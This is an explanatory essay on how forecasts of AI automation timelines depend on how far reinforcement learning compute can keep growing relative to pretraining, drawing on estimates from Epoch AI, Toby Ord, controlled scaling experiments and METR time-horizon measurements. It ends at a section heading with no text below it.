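# How AI timeline and takeoff forecasts depend on the room left to scale reinforcement learning

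## What happens when reinforcement learning compute catches up with pretraining compute?

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages that each use computing power ("compute"). Until 2024, nearly all training compute went into the first stage, pretraining. Since then, developers have rapidly expanded a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), which started so small that they could increase its compute tenfold within months and barely change the total. Many forecasts of when AI will automate AI research extrapolate from progress during this period. But RL compute can grow this fast only while it is a small share of the total, so these forecasts depend on what happens after that.

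The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Post-training is everything developers do to a model after that. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into fine-tuning on examples, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

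Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or reasoning RL, uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass a set of tests. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes the usual training loop, in which the model makes from a few to hundreds of attempts, or "rollouts", at each problem. A checker scores each rollout, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because the model attempts each problem repeatedly, RL needs relatively few problems but a lot of compute.

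Models trained with reasoning RL write long chains of reasoning before they answer. This created another way to improve performance, called inference scaling, which means using more compute on each answer, mostly by letting the model reason for longer. A developer pays for RL once per model but pays for inference on every question.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. Because the numbers are large and vary widely, people in the field count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A hundredfold increase is two OOMs, and a fourfold increase is about 0.6. Compute parity is when RL uses about as much compute as pretraining. The RL runway is how much further RL compute can grow while outpacing total training compute.

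Forecasters commonly measure capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at about 1.5 hours, meaning that o3 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about that long. Time horizons have grown quickly since 2024, and some forecasters expect superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

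For inputs, many models use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency is how much capability a unit of compute produces, relative to a base year. If a developer trains with ten times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold.

The forecasts usually predict when AI will reach one of two milestones. An automated coder (AC) is an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI developer, while a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can replace all of its human researchers. Takeoff is the period from automated coding or research to AI that far surpasses the best humans. A software intelligence explosion occurs if AI improves its own software ever faster during that period, without more hardware.

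### The convergence argument of 2025

DeepSeek-V3 illustrates how small post-training was. DeepSeek reports that the model took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train, with 2.664 million spent on pretraining, 119,000 on extending the context length, and 5,000 on post-training. Post-training was therefore less than 0.2% of the total, and 2.7 orders of magnitude below pretraining. A developer in this position could have increased post-training a hundredfold and added less than a fifth to the model's total GPU-hours.

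In 2025 Josh You, a data analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, asked how long increases on this scale could continue. The best clue to their speed was a chart that OpenAI had shown at the launch of o3. It plotted scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute, and showed o3 with ten times the compute of its predecessor, o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. OpenAI did not explain what the compute axis measured. He reasonably assumed it was RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%, which would be hard to believe if that were its total training compute.

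OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute o1 or o3 used, but Ege Erdil has estimated the figure for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3 that scored about as well as o1. He put R1's RL at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 20% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, at a cost of about $1 million. The largest training runs of any kind used more than 10²⁶ FLOP at the time; The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* names xAI's Grok 3 as one. Total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year.

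Other reasoning models were less informative. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used around 10²³ FLOP for RL, under 1% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 10²⁰, yet Llama-Nemotron's scores were comparable to those of R1 and o1. Both models had first been trained on reasoning produced by other companies' models, so their low RL compute is weak evidence of how much is needed to advance the frontier. Josh You also cited a January 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that every developer was still spending little on RL and that companies were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

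Tenfold growth every four months is 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Total training compute at the frontier grows by 0.6 OOMs a year, so RL compute closes the gap at 2.4 OOMs a year. If RL starts 3 OOMs behind, it catches up in 3 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 years, or 15 months. From R1's level, the gap is only 2.2 OOMs and takes about 11 months to close. If o1 matched R1, then o3 already used ten times as much RL compute, and catching up from there takes about 6 months. Tenfold growth every three to five months gives the following range.

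| Starting gap to the largest training runs | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 OOMs (o3, if o1 matched R1) | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 2.2 OOMs (R1's level) | 8 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 3 OOMs | 11 months | 15 months | 20 months |

You's forecast was that RL would reach the frontier "perhaps within a year". The unknowns have surprisingly little effect on the dates in the table. In the middle column, a sixtyfold error in the starting point moves the date by nine months.

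Once RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute, it can't grow faster than total training compute for long. Its growth falls from 3 OOMs a year to 0.6, so a tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of four. Developers can delay this slowdown slightly by shifting compute from pretraining to RL. If RL makes up a share *s* of a model's training compute, it can outgrow the total by at most log₁₀(1/*s*) OOMs, because it cannot exceed the total. At a share of 1%, that limit is 2 OOMs. At parity, the share is one half and the limit is 0.3 OOMs, or little more than a month of growth at the old pace.

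The fourfold growth of the total is also an assumption, though it has held up reasonably well by one measure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. These figures cover the company's whole capacity, which may not grow at the same rate as its largest training run.

Josh You qualified the argument in several ways. RL might stall before parity because there aren't enough problems that are difficult, varied and checkable. It might generalise poorly to work outside mathematics and coding. The experiments needed to find good problems and reward schemes might cost far more than the final run. On the other hand, better data and algorithms may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slows.

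### What "flattening" can mean

People who say that RL will flatten may mean that RL compute will grow more slowly, that each further OOM of it will improve performance less, or that performance will reach a ceiling. To see how these claims differ, suppose that each OOM of RL compute adds 10 points to a model's score on some test. If RL compute grows by 3 OOMs a year, the score rises by 30 points a year.

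If RL compute catches up with pretraining compute and nothing else changes, compute grows by 0.6 OOMs a year and the score by 6 points. Progress from scaling RL is then four fifths slower, even though each OOM still adds 10 points. If the gain per OOM also halves, to 5 points, the score rises by 3 points a year. If the score reaches a ceiling, it stops rising however much the developer spends.

If total training compute keeps to its trend, growth in RL compute must eventually slow, because RL cannot use more than the total, though the timing is open to dispute. This argument does not support the separate empirical claims that returns to RL will fall or that its gains will reach a ceiling. The curves from OpenAI and DeepSeek that Epoch AI relied on in 2025 looked roughly log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points. They covered only mathematics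 and coding, and Epoch AI's Josh You knew of no rigorous study of RL scaling comparable to those for pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord has since argued that returns to RL are very poor, and Epoch AI has replied that the data on RL scaling are thin.

The claim that performance has a ceiling is the hardest of these claims to establish from test scores, because scores can't go above 100%. A curve that levels off near the top may show only that the test doesn't have enough hard questions.

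Slower growth in compute also might not show up fully in capability, because training can become more efficient. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times more compute-efficient. The figure is xAI's own and describes a one-off gain. If it is right, the improvement was worth 0.8 OOMs of effective compute, more than the frontier gains from a year of growth in raw training compute. Parity limits raw compute, but forecasters still have to estimate how fast software efficiency will grow.

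### RL's share of compute by late 2026

In June 2025, Patel and AJ still described developers' spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. A month later, xAI made the first public claim to the contrary, writing in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute of any earlier RL run. Palazzolo also reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said Grok 4 had used ten times the RL compute of Grok 3.

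If xAI meant this literally, at least one developer had reached parity sooner than You expected. The claim could be true. If Grok 4's pretraining used about 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest earlier runs did, then Grok 3's RL would have used roughly 10²⁵, or about 17 times as much as R1's. But xAI gave no absolute figures, and "scale" could as easily refer to the number of chips in use as to the number of operations they performed.

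The clearest report of post-training compute overtaking pretraining compute comes from a smaller company, Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model, and that post-training had now used more compute than the model's pretraining. Performance on Cursor's internal coding benchmark continued to improve. For its later model Composer 2.5, Cursor puts additional training and RL at 85% of the compute, although "additional training" may include further pretraining. These figures show that a developer can use more compute on post-training than on pretraining and still find it worthwhile, but they don't show how close frontier models are to that point. Composer is a specialised coding model, and Composer 2.5 started from an openly available base whose pretraining Cursor did not have to fund.

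The most recent figures for the largest developers appear in Lambert's talk of November 2026, in a chart by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis that divides the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic by type of work. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2026, pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%, while the share for post-training, including RL, rises from 5% to 55%. If these figures are accurate, post-training now uses about eight times as much compute as pretraining.

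There are good reasons not to take the chart at face value. Its later quarters are estimates, and Lambert took it from a news site rather than from SemiAnalysis directly. More importantly, it covers everything the two companies run, including experiments and models that never reach the public. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for only a small part of developers' research and development compute. A company could devote most of its chips to RL experiments and still release a model whose pretraining used more compute than its RL.

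It is not obvious what should count as RL compute. Lambert points out that RL at the large developers includes other language models that grade the answers, systems that monitor the model's reasoning, and very long tasks. In one production run at Microsoft AI, the median software engineering attempt lasted 93 minutes. Patel and AJ add that RL performs fewer operations than pretraining and is memory-intensive. RL's share of a company's chips or spending may therefore be much higher than its share of FLOP, the unit used in You's argument.

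No reliable public estimate exists of RL's share of training compute for any leading model, but indirect evidence suggests that RL now uses roughly as much compute as pretraining. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, pretraining compute stayed constant for about 18 months, and every tenfold increase in RL compute raised the ratio of RL to pretraining compute tenfold.

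Reusing a base model also helps explain how pretraining could shrink to 7% of a company's compute, a figure that is hard to reconcile with some of the theory. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget. Pretraining gets the largest share, and the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds a different pattern in experiments that compare ways of splitting compute between the two stages for models of a given size. With small budgets, nearly everything should go to pretraining because RL achieves little on a weak base, but the best share for RL grows with the budget. Even with larger budgets, additional pretraining can help more than additional RL if the model gets 16 tries at a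 problem instead of one. Neither result settles which split is best at the frontier, and the calculation is different again for a developer that uses one pretraining run for several products.

Not knowing RL's exact share of training compute has only a limited effect on the forecast. If RL still makes up only 10% of a leading model's training compute, its runway is 1 OOM, which it would use up in about five months at the pace of o1 to o3. If the share is 1%, the runway would last about ten months. RL compute can outgrow total training compute for longer than this only if it grows more slowly than it did in 2024 and 2025, in which case part of the slowdown has already begun.

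## How much do returns to RL fall as its compute grows?

A forecaster who expects RL compute to grow more slowly still needs to know how much its growth was contributing to progress. Toby Ord estimated in late 2025 that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about as much as a twofold increase in pretraining compute (a third of an order of magnitude). He based this on a handful of OpenAI's charts, and it could easily be off by a factor of two. Controlled experiments haven't yet produced a better estimate, because most use far less compute than frontier training runs and their results fit differently shaped curves of performance against compute.

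### How Ord read the slopes

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. One plots o1's score on AIME against the compute used for RL training, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer. Each chart has a logarithmic compute axis covering about two orders of magnitude, and the points lie close to a straight line, so Ord could compare the slopes even though OpenAI gave no absolute figures.

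On the inference chart, 100 times more compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per order of magnitude (OOM). On the RL chart, 100 times more compute raises it from about 33% to 66%, or about 16.5 points per OOM. The same gain therefore takes about twice as many OOMs of RL compute. Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more inference compute or about 10,000 times more RL compute. His RL figure is rounded, since at exactly 16.5 points per OOM the gain would take 3.6 OOMs, or about 4,000 times more compute.

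The chart from o3's launch shows a similar result over four OOMs. The AIME score rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per OOM.

Ord also compared how many tokens released models used. With ten times the RL compute of o1, o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. Ten times more RL compute therefore had the same effect as about three times more inference compute, or half an order of magnitude, which matches the slopes. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

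To compare RL with pretraining, Ord used estimates from Jones (2021) and from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) of Epoch AI, who both found that 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about 100 times more training compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, then 1,000 times more inference compute is worth 1,000,000 times more RL compute. That much more RL compute is therefore worth about 100 times more pretraining compute, roughly the increase between successive GPT generations from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Ord calls this an educated guess.

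Ord thought that developers had already scaled RL about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by nearly a million. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, even a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. Ord expected one more affordable tenfold increase in his original essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), and allowed for one or two in the November paper.

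### How far to trust the estimate

Ord's inference slope has more support than his RL slope. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AIME and several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, also climb from 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference. The RL training curves all come from OpenAI and show only AIME scores. Ord argues that other developers can't be scaling much better, since their models perform about as well as OpenAI's. That argument is reasonable but indirect, because developers with different returns could reach the same score by using different amounts of compute.

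The comparisons between released models are weaker evidence than they appear. OpenAI has not said how much RL compute GPT-5 used. Ord observes that GPT-5's results would fit a tenfold increase over o3, but this can't confirm the exchange rate without independent evidence of that increase. OpenAI probably also improved its training problems, algorithms and reward schemes between models. If so, part of the gain that Ord credits to RL compute came from those improvements, and an OOM of RL compute improves performance even less than he estimates.

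Other objections suggest that Ord is too pessimistic. He links the poor slope to his earlier argument that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction. But a constant disadvantage does not make a slope shallower. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute, its curve would sit four OOMs to the right, and each additional OOM would still add the same number of points. The disadvantage could explain the slope only if it grew as training continued.

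Longer episodes would have that effect. An episode, or rollout, usually gets one score, however long it is. When DeepSeek used RL alone to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model, the average response grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this growth in length alone halves the slope of performance against the logarithm of compute.

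If episode length explained half of the shortfall and developers could stop episodes from getting longer, two OOMs of pretraining would equal three OOMs of RL instead of six, so an OOM of RL would be worth two thirds of an OOM of pretraining. This is probably too generous to RL, since developers lengthen episodes for good reasons. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) found that raising the limit on responses from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. Developers such as Microsoft AI are also moving to tasks that take much longer.

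Developers might also get larger gains from added RL compute by buying better problems. While RL was cheap, it was easier to add compute than to write new problems, so models may have practised too long on too few. As RL becomes a large expense, spending on problems makes more sense. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against this. In its small experiments, reusing a small set of good problems worked nearly as well as having more of them.

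The weakest part of this estimate may be the exchange rate between inference and pretraining. Jones studied AI systems that play board games, and the result may not carry over to language models that write out their reasoning. If 100 times more inference were worth 100 times more pretraining, an OOM of RL would be worth half an OOM of pretraining, even with Ord's slopes unchanged. A range of one third to two thirds of an OOM of pretraining per OOM of RL seems fair, with some chance that the true value is lower.

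### What controlled experiments find

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of doing RL. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured how often it solved 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. Their longest run used a recipe they call ScaleRL and took 100,000 GPU-hours, as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. They fitted the results with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

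R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the score after compute C, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted this sigmoid to data from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. The second half of the run followed the predicted curve closely. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%. When they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5%.

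This is good evidence of a ceiling, but only for one model and one set of problems. The experiments scaled compute by training repeatedly on the same roughly 50,000 problems. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling, although they slowed progress at first. A developer that keeps improving its models and problems may never stay on one scaling curve long enough to reach its ceiling.

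The fitted curve is also much steeper than OpenAI's. In the long training run, B was about 1.7, which means a model has made 2% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid. Nearly all the improvement therefore happens within two OOMs, whereas scores on OpenAI's chart rise steadily over four. Either OpenAI's method has a much flatter curve or, more likely, OpenAI kept changing the models, problems or response lengths as it scaled. In the second case, Ord's slope would describe a series of improved training runs, which is closer to what a forecaster needs than the curve of a single run.

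Tan and colleagues found no ceiling below a perfect score. They ran RL on 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems and between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP. The share of problems that a model got wrong, L, followed a power law:

log L = −k log C + E

Under this law, each OOM of compute removes the same proportion of the remaining errors. The rate of improvement, k, was higher for larger models, but the advantage of size shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. The largest runs used about 6,000 times less compute than Erdil's estimate for R1, so the law is of little use for predicting returns at the frontier unless it holds over several more OOMs.

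### Why the shape of the curve matters

The choice of curve matters little over a short range and a great deal over a long one. The table takes a hypothetical model that now scores 50% and extends its score along a straight line with Ord's slope, along a power law, and along a sigmoid. The power law uses an illustrative k of 0.1, which removes 21% of the remaining errors per OOM. The sigmoid rises from 35% to a ceiling of 65%, with a B of 1.7.

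| Further RL compute | Straight line, 15 points per OOM | Power law | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 65% | 60% | 64% |
| 100 times | 80% | 68% | 65% |
| 1,000 times | 95% | 75% | 65% |

The straight line and the sigmoid differ by one percentage point after one OOM of compute and by 30 points after three. The straight line can't continue, since a fourth OOM would take it past 100%. At high compute, a sigmoid turns into a power law that approaches the ceiling A, so in the long run the power law and the sigmoid differ mostly in the height of their ceilings.

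Log-linear and sigmoid curves are just as hard to tell apart in real training runs. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a log-linear curve, like the table's straight line, and a sigmoid to two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, and both curves fitted almost perfectly. When they extended training to nearly twice the compute, the run with only mathematics problems stayed close to the log-linear curve, while the run that added coding problems levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. They also show mathematically, for a simplified model of RL, that both curves approximate the same training process over a short stretch. A good fit to past data is therefore poor evidence about returns over the next two or three OOMs.

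Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions over a similarly short range, at most a doubling of compute in their longest run. The closest thing to a longer test from a leading developer is Meta's report, which Cheng and colleagues cite, that its Muse Spark model made log-linear gains as RL continued. But those gains were on the training tasks, where scores may rise even when the model gets no better at anything else. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, RL on mathematics reliably improved mathematics scores, while scores on other subjects sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

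Some of the flattening may come from how performance is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games. They could not reliably extrapolate the agents' raw scores. They then ranked the agents against each other with Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other, and the trend held at up to 100 times more compute. On the standard Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute of another would beat it about four times in five. These agents are not language models, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law. But time horizons, like Elo ratings, have no maximum, so a forecast based on them avoids the flattening that is inevitable with a percentage score.

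Better pretraining can also make RL more effective. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports chess experiments with models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. RL gains were roughly log-linear, and models pretrained on more data gained more from each OOM of RL. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. If this holds at the frontier, the value of an OOM of RL would fall while a developer keeps training the same base model and recover when the developer switches to a better one.

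### From RL growth to pretraining-equivalent growth

Ord's ratio can be turned into an annual rate for a forecast. He does not make this calculation himself, and it assumes that the ratio stays constant and that gains from RL and pretraining add up. If an OOM of RL is worth r OOMs of pretraining, then:

pretraining-equivalent growth = pretraining growth + r × RL growth

If r is one third, RL adds 1 pretraining-equivalent OOM a year while its compute grows by 3 OOMs a year. After parity, RL compute grows by 0.6 OOMs a year, so RL adds only 0.2. RL alone would take two years at the pre-parity rate, or ten at the post-parity rate, to add as much as 100 times more pretraining compute. The table combines RL's contribution with pretraining growth of 0.6 OOMs a year, both before and after parity. Its figures are in pretraining-equivalent OOMs a year, except for r.

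| Value of r | RL before parity | RL after parity | Total before parity | Total after parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 2/3 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The total falls by between half and three fifths, depending on r. The slowdown is smallest when returns to RL are poorest, because RL then contributed less to the fast period. Someone who thinks RL scales very badly should therefore expect a milder slowdown at parity, but also has to explain the fast progress since 2024 in some other way, such as better algorithms or longer inference.

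The result is sensitive to how fast pretraining grows. If OpenAI kept GPT-4o as its base from o1 to GPT-5, its pretraining growth was zero and, with r at one third, the total before parity was 1.0. If pretraining then grows again by 0.6 OOMs a year, the total after parity is 0.8, and progress from training compute slows by only a fifth. If pretraining still doesn't grow, the total falls to 0.2.

These rates leave out software efficiency. In an early version of their recipe, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% just by using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer. The change mattered much less once they made their other improvements, and they did not test on AIME. Still, on Ord's slope, a nine-point gain would take 0.6 OOMs more RL compute, which is a year of growth after parity.

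## Were the fast gains since 2024 a one-time catch-up or a lasting trend?

The estimates above imply that progress from training compute should fall by about half once RL reaches parity with pretraining. RL had probably come close to parity by 2026, so measurements of AI capabilities should show a slowdown of that size, but so far most show none. Benchmark scores rose through 2026 about as fast as they had since 2024, and several forecasters who expected a slowdown that year got the timing wrong. They could still be right about RL, because pretraining and AI-assisted research seem to have sped up just as RL's growth was due to slow.

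### How much the two readings differ

Time horizons doubled about every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but about every four months in the later part of that period. If the fast gains were a one-time catch-up, RL gave developers a temporary boost while its compute rose from almost nothing to parity. After that, horizons go back to doubling every seven months, and AI stays ahead of the old trend but its lead stops growing. If the gains are a lasting trend, whatever changed in 2024 keeps working after parity, and horizons keep doubling every four months.

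A short calculation gives the size of the lead. If horizons double every *d* months for *N* months, they go through *N*/*d* doublings, which would have taken 7*N*/*d* months at the old rate. Every later date on the old trend therefore comes forward by:

shift = N × (7/d − 1)

With a four-month doubling time, the shift is 0.75*N*, which is nine months for a one-year catch-up and 18 months for a two-year catch-up. The table lists the shift for other cases.

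| Length of the catch-up | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 18 months | 24 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 24 months | 32 months | 18 months | 10 months |

Even if the fast gains were a one-time catch-up, AI should still reach each milestone about two years earlier than the old trend implied. If the fast period began in April 2024 and ended in November 2026, with horizons doubling every four months, the shift is already 23 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, does the same calculation for two years of 3.5-month doublings and finds that horizons end up about ten times longer than on the old trend, a head start of about two years. In 2025 some people who favoured the catch-up reading put the whole effect at less than a year. With four-month doublings, that is correct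 if the catch-up lasts less than 16 months. At the pace of o1 to o3, RL would have closed a gap of 3 OOMs in 15 months, but the fast period has lasted much longer.

The readings also imply different times for the remaining doublings. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, which would take 28 months at the fast rate and 49 at the slow one. The table also includes two shorter targets and a middle case in which the fast rate lasts one more year.

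| Target horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Every 4 months for a year, then every 7 | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 5 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 14 months | 15 months | 24 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 28 months | 40 months | 49 months |

If the count starts in May 2026, the horizon reaches a working year in September 2028 at the fast rate, September 2029 in the middle case and June 2030 at the slow rate. A forecaster who thinks week-long tasks are enough to transform AI research hardly needs to decide between the readings, but one who thinks it will take year-long tasks has to allow for the 21 months between the fast and slow rates.

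### What the measurements show

Most of the data on time horizons come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on a set of software tasks. In January 2026, METR published new estimates of 50% horizons, based on a larger set of tasks (METR 2026). Horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, or about every seven months, as in the earlier estimates. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

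The 89-day doubling time is uncertain, partly because it depends on the choice of tasks. The old tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, so changing the tasks made progress look about a fifth faster. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The longest tasks matter most for recent models, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

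Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. More than two and a half of those six doublings were below 30 minutes, so a good part of the measured speed-up in 2024 and early 2025 may have come from crossing this easier range.

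This can't explain the pace since then. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes when it came out in April 2025, well past the easy stretch. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is three doublings in less than 13 months, or about one every four months. If o3 had marked the end of a catch-up, the horizon should have doubled less than twice in that time.

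The individual estimates are too uncertain to show much about shorter periods. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 1.4 times in seven months, or once every five months, which looks like the start of a slowdown. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Even if o3's estimate were exact, the doubling time could have been anything from three months to more than a year.

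The trend over several years is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the fast rate. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish sooner and so make long tasks look shorter than they are. If it did, true growth has been faster than the chart shows.

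By then, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the most capable models. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger set "nearly saturated", and since May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The value for Mythos Preview is right at that limit. A slowdown or acceleration that began in the summer of 2026 would therefore have been hard to detect with these tasks.

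METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), was published on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on work that requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. We would expect this pattern if RL on checkable tasks had driven much of the progress. A steady trend on checkable tasks could therefore continue for some time without AI becoming able to do the rest of a researcher's job.

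Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, is a second source of data that doesn't depend on METR's tasks. In spring 2024 the best score began to rise about twice as fast as before, and it continued at that pace through September 2026. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Because these rates come from different versions of the index, the difference between them is weak evidence that progress has accelerated again. Both rates are evidence against a return to the old rate, which would be about 7 or 8 points a year.

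Progress on real work is harder to judge. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks, and the forecasts built on them, greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He points to OpenAI's research tasks, where the length that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He is clearly right that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed only 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The length they complete 50% of the time was therefore probably no more than a few hours on this work, compared with 16 hours or more on METR's tasks.

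OpenAI's figures give Naam less support on growth. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better in October on the longer tasks than in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. That is faster than the old trend and may be consistent with the new one. Naam's figures cover only four months and use a stricter success rate. OpenAI also cautions, as the Russian article notes, that its staff may have given agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved, which could distort either comparison.

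### Who expected a slowdown

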